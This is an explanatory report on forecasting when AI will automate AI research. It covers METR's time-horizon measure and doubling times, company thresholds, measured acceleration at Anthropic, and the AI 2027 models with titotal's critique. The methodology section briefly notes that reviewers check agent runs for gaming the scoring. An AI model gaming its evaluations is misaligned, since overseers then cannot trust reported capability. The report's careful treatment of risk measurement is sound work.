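# Forecasting when AI will automate AI research by extending capability trends

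## What is being extrapolated, and toward which thresholds?

AI companies delegate a growing share of their research and engineering work to the models they already have. Automating AI research would mean delegating all of it, from deciding what to try and writing the code to running the experiments and interpreting the results. The prospect gets so much attention because better AI would help build still better AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees agreed much less about when it would happen.

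One way to forecast when AI will automate AI research is to extrapolate: take a capability that people have measured for several years and extend its trend until it reaches a level that would count as automation. That level is a research automation threshold, and the date when the extended trend reaches it is the crossing date. Two forecasters who agree about the trend can still publish dates years apart because they chose different thresholds.

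### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A benchmark score of 70% means little to anyone who doesn't know the test, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed expressing ability in hours of human work instead. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, 50% unless otherwise stated. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task.

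The work starts with a fixed set of test tasks, called a task suite. METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

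Then the agents have their turn. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working step by step. It attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

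where t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and the fit supplies h and β for each agent. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and one time in three on tasks twice as long. The logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

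METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite and partly on chance variation between attempts at the same task.

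The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Many people misread them as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Conversely, an agent left alone to solve a thousand one-hour mathematics problems might be busy for a long time, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among many workers. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

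METR times people who start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same code for years would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

METR has had to extend its task suite as models improved. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November 20 update, which covers a wider range. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

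### Doubling time and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Each horizon describes one agent, so forecasters get a trend by plotting the longest horizon that any model had reached by each date. On a logarithmic axis, those points have fallen close to a straight line since 2019, which means the horizon has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. Forecasters usually state this rate as a doubling time, the time the frontier horizon takes to double. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 2019–2025 rate at a little less than two doublings a year, which is a doubling time of somewhat over six months. More recent estimates are around four months.

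Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the horizon doubles every six months or every four. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon in January 2026, at about five hours. If that doubles every six months, it reaches 20 hours after one year and 80 after two. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours after one year and 320 after two.

Some forecasters extend a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. A single benchmark can track AI progress only for a while, because every model fails it at first and every good model passes it a few years later. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical fit gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts how well the model does on the benchmark. Epoch can then compare models that never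 took the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026. The ECI is broader than the time horizon, but its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon of eight hours refers to a familiar amount of programming work. The ECI is therefore better suited to measuring whether progress has sped up than to describing what a model can do. Even measuring a speed-up this way assumes that a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point lower down.

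### Thresholds on what AI can do

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on METR's measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The group forecasts two milestones. An AI company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher once it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

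The advantage of these definitions is that they compare AI with people as a real company would. An AI that is worse than people at part of the job can still be the better choice if it is fast and cheap enough at the rest. The drawback is that no company will ever face the choice in that form, so somebody has to judge what it would choose. The Superhuman AI Researcher is also the much more demanding milestone. A program can often check whether code works, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, which makes it harder to train AI on that kind of work.

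In the fall of 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as AI that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

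This threshold is the closest one here to a time horizon, since "a few days" is a task length. But OpenAI states no success rate, and human direction can include a lot of help. In OpenAI's usage data for the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. METR's agents get no such help, so meeting OpenAI's threshold would be a different achievement from reaching a METR horizon of several days. The "automated AI researcher" planned for March 2028 is vaguer because OpenAI gives no task length for it. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

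Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets another capability threshold. Anthropic will count it as met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This threshold is stricter than the Automated Coder, which covers only software engineering.

Some definitions are looser. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a broad one, AI "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", and contrasted it with an older definition that requires AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. OpenAI's coding agents already meet the broad definition.

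### Thresholds on research speed

Anthropic's policy also has an alternative condition based on how AI has affected the pace of progress, rather than on what AI could do if a company put it to work. Anthropic will count its threshold as met if it observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate, and if it is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation rather than more staff or computing power. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

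"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9×. Double the rate is then 9 × 9, or 81×, in a year. An earlier version of the policy could be read as setting the threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to rule that reading out.

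The two readings are very different. Labor uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, at a factor of four, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples each year whether or not AI helps, so reaching 81× requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need computing power as well as people. If the two inputs matter equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each, tripling the pace with no extra computing power takes nine times the labor.

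Cotra (2026) does essentially this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and gets an uplift of four to nine. Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The equal weights are an assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Still, doubling overall progress seems to require much more than doubling researchers' output.

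A company could cross a speed threshold before a capability threshold. In a May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The opposite order is also possible, since a company might have an Automated Coder but too little computing power for experiments to raise its overall pace much.

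### Why a change of speed takes months to confirm

METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon. Measuring the rate of progress takes much longer, because it requires fitting a slope to the scores of multiple models, and those scores scatter around the trend line. If models are released at a steady pace and their scatter is independent, the error in the fitted slope shrinks with the 1.5 power of the observation period, so a year of data gives an estimate about eight times as precise as three months of data does.

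The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Even with a full year of data at the new pace and the company's cooperation, other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is almost a tripling.

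Outsiders would have had to wait longer. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's condition also depends on what caused the acceleration, so even a firm estimate of the slope would settle only half of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

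METR's verdicts are also delayed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July 15, nearly four months earlier. In a filing for its share offering that same week, Anthropic wrote only that it might soon meet its threshold of dramatic acceleration.

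The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Relying on measurements of research speed means waiting. By the time they are conclusive, the faster progress has been under way for months, and the models it produced already exist. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", allows for a forecast, possibly for this reason.

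Forecasters therefore extend trends in capability, which they can measure one model at a time and project before any speedup has happened. This lets them forecast earlier, but they must also infer the speedup from the capability. Capability thresholds are not simple to test either. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Of these thresholds, only OpenAI's intern has a stated task length, so a forecaster who wants to extend a time-horizon trend to any of the others has to choose a length.

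## How does a trend in task length become a date?

Once a forecaster has chosen a task length, the date when the trend reaches it depends on the frontier time horizon and its doubling time. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the disagreement about dates comes from the numbers people put into it.

### Counting the doublings

Suppose the frontier horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months. After T months it will be

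h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/D)

To find when it reaches a threshold H, set h(T) equal to H and solve for T:

T = D × log₂(H/h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by D converts it to months. A threshold eight times as long as the present horizon is three doublings away, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR gives a current starting point. According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this task length, or horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This report counts a work week as 40 hours. METR counts a work month as 167 hours, and a work year is about 2,000 hours.

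| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

METR originally measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025. Counting from November 2026, this slower rate gives a month-long horizon in early 2028 and a year-long one in early 2030. The faster rate gives mid-2027 and mid-2028.

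Strictly, the count should start on the release date of the model that set the present horizon, because METR plots horizons against release dates. The models in the November update were already public, so the crossing dates fall a little earlier than these. These dates are also for public releases, but a company has its own models before anyone else does, and the relevant date for automating AI research is when the company has access. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* includes a separate adjustment for that delay in its forecast.

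### Why forecasters extend an exponential

The formula works only if the horizon grows exponentially, so that every doubling takes equally long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* compares exponential growth with two alternatives. Under linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the horizon reaches infinity on a particular date.

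The choice of curve can affect the date more than everything else combined. The frontier horizon rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a gain of about ten minutes a year. A linear trend at that rate would take about a thousand years to reach 167 hours, while the exponential trend would take less than five.

METR preferred the exponential because it fit the data very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), while the linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. More flexible curves, such as a double exponential, would have fit at least as closely, but METR had only 11 frontier models to work with and thought these curves were more likely to fit noise than to predict anything. A logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, looks just like an exponential until it starts to level off. METR explains that small differences in the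 early data can therefore produce very different ceilings.

Future doublings may take more or less time than past ones. METR points out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such an AI, the horizon will have grown faster than exponentially over the long run.

Some past doublings were also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than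 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and late 2024. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore reflect doublings that were easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, and they find no comparable flat stretch above 30 minutes. But nearly all of the tasks they analyzed are much shorter than a month, so extrapolating to a month or a year requires assuming that the steady relationship continues.

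### The doubling time

In METR's 2025 paper, the forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. The paper's example starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one work month would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If each doubling took twice as long, the wait would grow by another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the estimate, the wait would grow by one doubling, or 0.6 years.

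Errors in the doubling time and the starting horizon now have more similar effects on the date. The effect of an error in the doubling time is proportional to the number of doublings left, while halving the starting horizon always adds exactly one doubling. When eight doublings remained, using twice the doubling time delayed the date eight times as much as halving the starting horizon. Going from 40 hours to a work month takes only about two doublings, so the delay is now about twice as much. For a work year, the doubling time still has a much larger effect than the starting horizon.

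To pick a doubling time, forecasters have to decide how far back to look. METR first got a doubling time of about six months using models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months using the 2024 models alone. To extend the series back to models as weak as GPT-2, METR wrote 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. The doubling time was 212 days for the series from 2019 to early 2025, and 191 days for models from 2023 onward without the very short tasks.

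A long series is less noisy, but it averages over years in which companies built AI differently. Since 2024 they have increasingly trained models to carry out long sequences of actions. METR thought this was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, but acknowledged that the gains so far could be a one-time boost. Forecasters who use only recent data assume that the faster growth will last.

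METR's 95% confidence interval for the 212-day doubling time ran from 171 to 249 days. METR calculated it with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. Each time, METR randomly drew families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, with repeats allowed. It then drew tasks from each chosen family and individual runs from each chosen task, and recalculated the models' horizons and the trend from the new dataset. The interval covers the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 repetitions. Drawing individual tasks without regard to family would have treated ten similar crosswords as ten independent pieces of evidence and made the interval too narrow.

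For the eight doublings between o1 and a work month, that interval alone corresponds to a wait of between 3.7 and 5.5 years.

### The projection of March 2025

METR's own projection accounted for more sources of error than the doubling-time interval did. The researchers also varied the models in the dataset, the task weights, and the human completion times, and calculated when the trend would reach 167 hours under each variation. Their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

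METR repeated the exercise with the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. It had much less confidence in this version because the trend was based on six models. The AI Futures Project summarized the two forecasts as 2030 and 2027, so changing only the period used to measure the trend moved the date by about three years.

Frontier models have since moved well ahead of METR's main projection. METR had called the extrapolation naive, and its interval excluded what it considered the two largest uncertainties: whether the growth rate would change, and whether results on its test tasks would apply to real work. The two-year interval, for an event almost five years away, therefore reflects only how precisely METR knew the past trend.

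### The starting horizon

An error in the starting horizon moves the date by the same amount however distant the threshold is, and the error can be large. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months at the current rate. A horizon of one work month was five doublings away from the low end and 1.3 from the high end.

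The interval was so wide because the test was barely hard enough to measure the model's limit. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails few tasks, there is little evidence of how much more it could do, so the interval extends much further up than down. METR also had to estimate the human times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

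METR's intervals for individual models also treat the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. METR also leaves out attempts in which people failed, and accounting for those raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

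In the example, a factor of 2.3 means the true starting horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would then reach one work month in 3 to 12 months instead of 7. Changing the doubling time by 10% moves the same date by less than a month.

The doubling time is steadier than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If the tasks in the suite are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, stronger people may have done the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's figures suggest, and the true doubling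 time would be shorter.

Forecasters can start the extrapolation from the newest record or from the fitted trend line. A record is more likely than an ordinary result to be a lucky measurement, so starting there tends to give dates that are slightly too early. The trend line averages out luck, but if growth has recently sped up, it lags behind the best models.

### The height of the threshold

Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers, let alone researchers. METR chose a month for two reasons. First, Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do.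 But Ngo was writing about AI that is good at most kinds of task, while METR's forecast covers only software and research tasks.

The forecast date even depends on how a month is defined. METR uses 167 hours because people cannot work around the clock. Counting every hour in a calendar month, about 730, would add 2.1 doublings, as many as there are between a work week and a work month.

For its own forecast, the AI Futures Project asked experts what horizon an AI would need to code at least as well as the best humans. One expert's estimate averaged about six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. The frontier has already passed the bottom of that interval. Going from 40 hours to the top would take 6.6 doublings, or two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

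The group's in-house forecaster gave an interval for the threshold that extended to 1,200 years, reasoning that METR's tasks might be such a poor proxy for real work that a horizon of centuries on them corresponds to a few months in practice. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the threshold, 1,200 work years is only about 16 doublings from 40 hours, which would take just under five years if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. However, it is a lot to assume that the rate will stay the same for 16 more doublings.

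The right threshold might also be lower than a month. Cotra observes that longer human projects are usually easier to divide. Hardly anyone could split an hour of debugging among several people, but teams routinely split up work that would take one person a month. If all long projects can be broken into pieces of two weeks or less, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks, one doubling from 40 hours, could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would work completely, because dividing a project well is itself hard. Splitting a six-month project into parts that people can do without understanding the whole might be a two-month task.

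### The success rate

All the dates so far are for agents that fail half the time. On METR's logistic curve, the horizon at any other success rate q is

h_q = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For 80% success, (1 − q)/q is one quarter, which puts the 80% horizon 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a gap of two doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore moves a forecast later by another year at 3.6 months per doubling, or by almost two years at seven months per doubling. If GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap, it would take about 20 months at the faster rate to reach a month-long horizon at 80% success, rather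 than seven months at 50%.

It is less clear whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same over time. In a 2025 paper, METR found almost identical doubling times at the two success rates, 212 and 213 days. If the doubling times are the same, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay every crossing date by the same amount. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. If that continued, the delay would be greater for longer tasks.

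Some of the widening is probably noise. METR measured the two models on different versions of its suite and estimates β separately for each. Nguyen and Fithian found that one β for all models predicted results outside the fitted data better on 11 of 12 measures. With a single β, the gap is the same for every model.

People who hand over a month of work may well want better odds than 80%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A logistic curve with the β implied by Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure is a poor estimate because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, but it does show how little one can infer from a 12-hour horizon at 50% about what a model can do reliably.

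### What the date refers to

If the formula gives mid-2027 for a task length of one work month, the forecast is that a public model will then have a 50% horizon of that length on tasks like METR's. The formula has no term for AI's effect on research.

Leaving research out also affects the date itself, because using a fixed doubling time means assuming that AI will not speed up its own development before it reaches the threshold. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a month-long horizon. The frontier is now at 40 hours, within that range.

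## How do forecasters get from task length to automated research?

A forecaster who wants a date for automated research must also estimate how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over the work, and how much AI will speed up its own development before then. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempts. It published one model with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced it that December. Both models use the task-length trend to forecast only automated coding, and rely on separate assumptions for the rest of research.

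### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. An AI company has one when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This standard is stricter than the one for the Automated Coder, which only has to be worth more to the company than its human engineers.

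Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method counts doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025 and the faster but less certain recent trends.

Forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon. Jurkovic put it at about six weeks of work and Lifland at ten years. Lifland judged that an AI would need to complete real six-month projects 80% of the time. He then multiplied by 20 to convert this to METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and the people METR timed were new to the code. On issues from METR's code repositories, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Multiplying by 20 adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at a steady 4.5 months each.

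Lifland and Jurkovic then accounted for the speed-up from AI with a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. It starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI improves, reaching 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's when the superhuman coder arrives. They assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and that AI does not speed up the other half, which comes from growth in computing power. A multiplier of 8.5 therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

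Lifland and Jurkovic also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month for the delay before public release. They ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the numbers from a range each time. Lifland's median forecast was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### Superexponential growth

The simulation also samples the shape of the trend. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% chance, superexponential growth 45%, and growth that slows down 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even if AI contributes nothing to research.

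If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose D is four months and r is 0.9. The first three doublings take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, and the first ten take 26 months in total. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total can never exceed D/(1 − r), which is 40 months. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times within 40 months and becomes infinite at the end of them, while an exponential trend with the same first doubling time would have doubled ten times.

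The table applies the formula to the forecast's starting point, a 15-minute horizon whose first doubling takes 4.5 months. It leaves out the speed-up from AI and the two smaller terms.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential wait | Superexponential wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
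| 1,200 work years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagree about the time horizon a superhuman coder requires. Their disagreement shifts the forecast arrival date by 28 months if horizons grow exponentially but by less than eight months if they grow superexponentially, so the required horizon makes little difference to a forecaster who assumes superexponential growth.

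The main argument for such a curve is that the skills people use to manage long projects, such as breaking work into parts, revising plans and noticing mistakes, help with projects of almost any length. Once AI has these skills, further doublings should be easier. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project expected the step from one second to one day to require more new skills than the step from one year to 100,000 years, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

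### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks that resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as making training code run faster. Each task has a continuous score. On the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic used, people who worked for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts.

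Lifland and Jurkovic set the target score at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assumed it would level off at around 2.0, and projected that AI would reach the target in 2026.

An AI at that level would still be working on short, self-contained problems with access to a scoring program. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the gaps between this work and an engineer's real job, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each one. The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates.

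| What AI must still learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

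These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, before any speed-up from AI. Task length is the largest gap for Lifland and Jurkovic, and they could calculate it from METR's trend. Most of the other estimates are closer to guesses. To estimate the gap for vague goals, Jurkovic compared AI's results on METR's messier and cleaner tasks. Results on the messier tasks lagged by 15 months for tasks that took people less than an hour, and by seven months for longer ones. Jurkovic's own estimate was only three months, partly because he expected AI that can manage very long projects to have closed much of the gap already.

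This method gave a median of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than his median from either method, because he expected factors the models left out to cause more delay than acceleration.

### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecast's text and code. One objection is that, under the formula for superexponential growth, the horizon becomes infinite after a time D/(1 − r), which depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. With the forecast's numbers, this takes 45 months even if the horizon starts at a nanosecond. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. Lifland and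 Jurkovic had also fixed the reduction per doubling at 10%, so their simulation did not include uncertainty about one of its most influential numbers.

titotal found little reason to prefer this curve over others. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the faster growth since 2024, but that could equally be a temporary bump or the start of a new, steady exponential. They had also pointed out that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes growth look faster than it is, which weakens the case for acceleration, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. As for long tasks getting easier to extend, titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they can learn from far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

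titotal then ran the model backward to see whether it reproduced the past. With Jurkovic's median parameters, the superexponential curve did not match METR's measurements at all. The progress multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024.

Even a good fit would have been weak evidence for the forecast, because curves that fit the same data can diverge later. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. For METR's eleven data points, titotal preferred METR's plain exponential to a model with nine or more parameters.

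The second method had a similar problem. When titotal fitted the S-curve's ceiling to the RE-Bench scores, it came out close to the existing record, and AI would never have reached 1.5. The forecast of 2026 therefore depended on assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. However, the simulation drew dates from each forecaster's own range instead of using the fitted date. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he told titotal that the curve had informed the forecasters' ranges.

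### What the AI Futures Project changed and what it defended

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The most consequential mistake was a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the progress multiplier at 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The bug made overall progress at the halfway point twice as fast as without AI, when it should have been about 1.4 times as fast.

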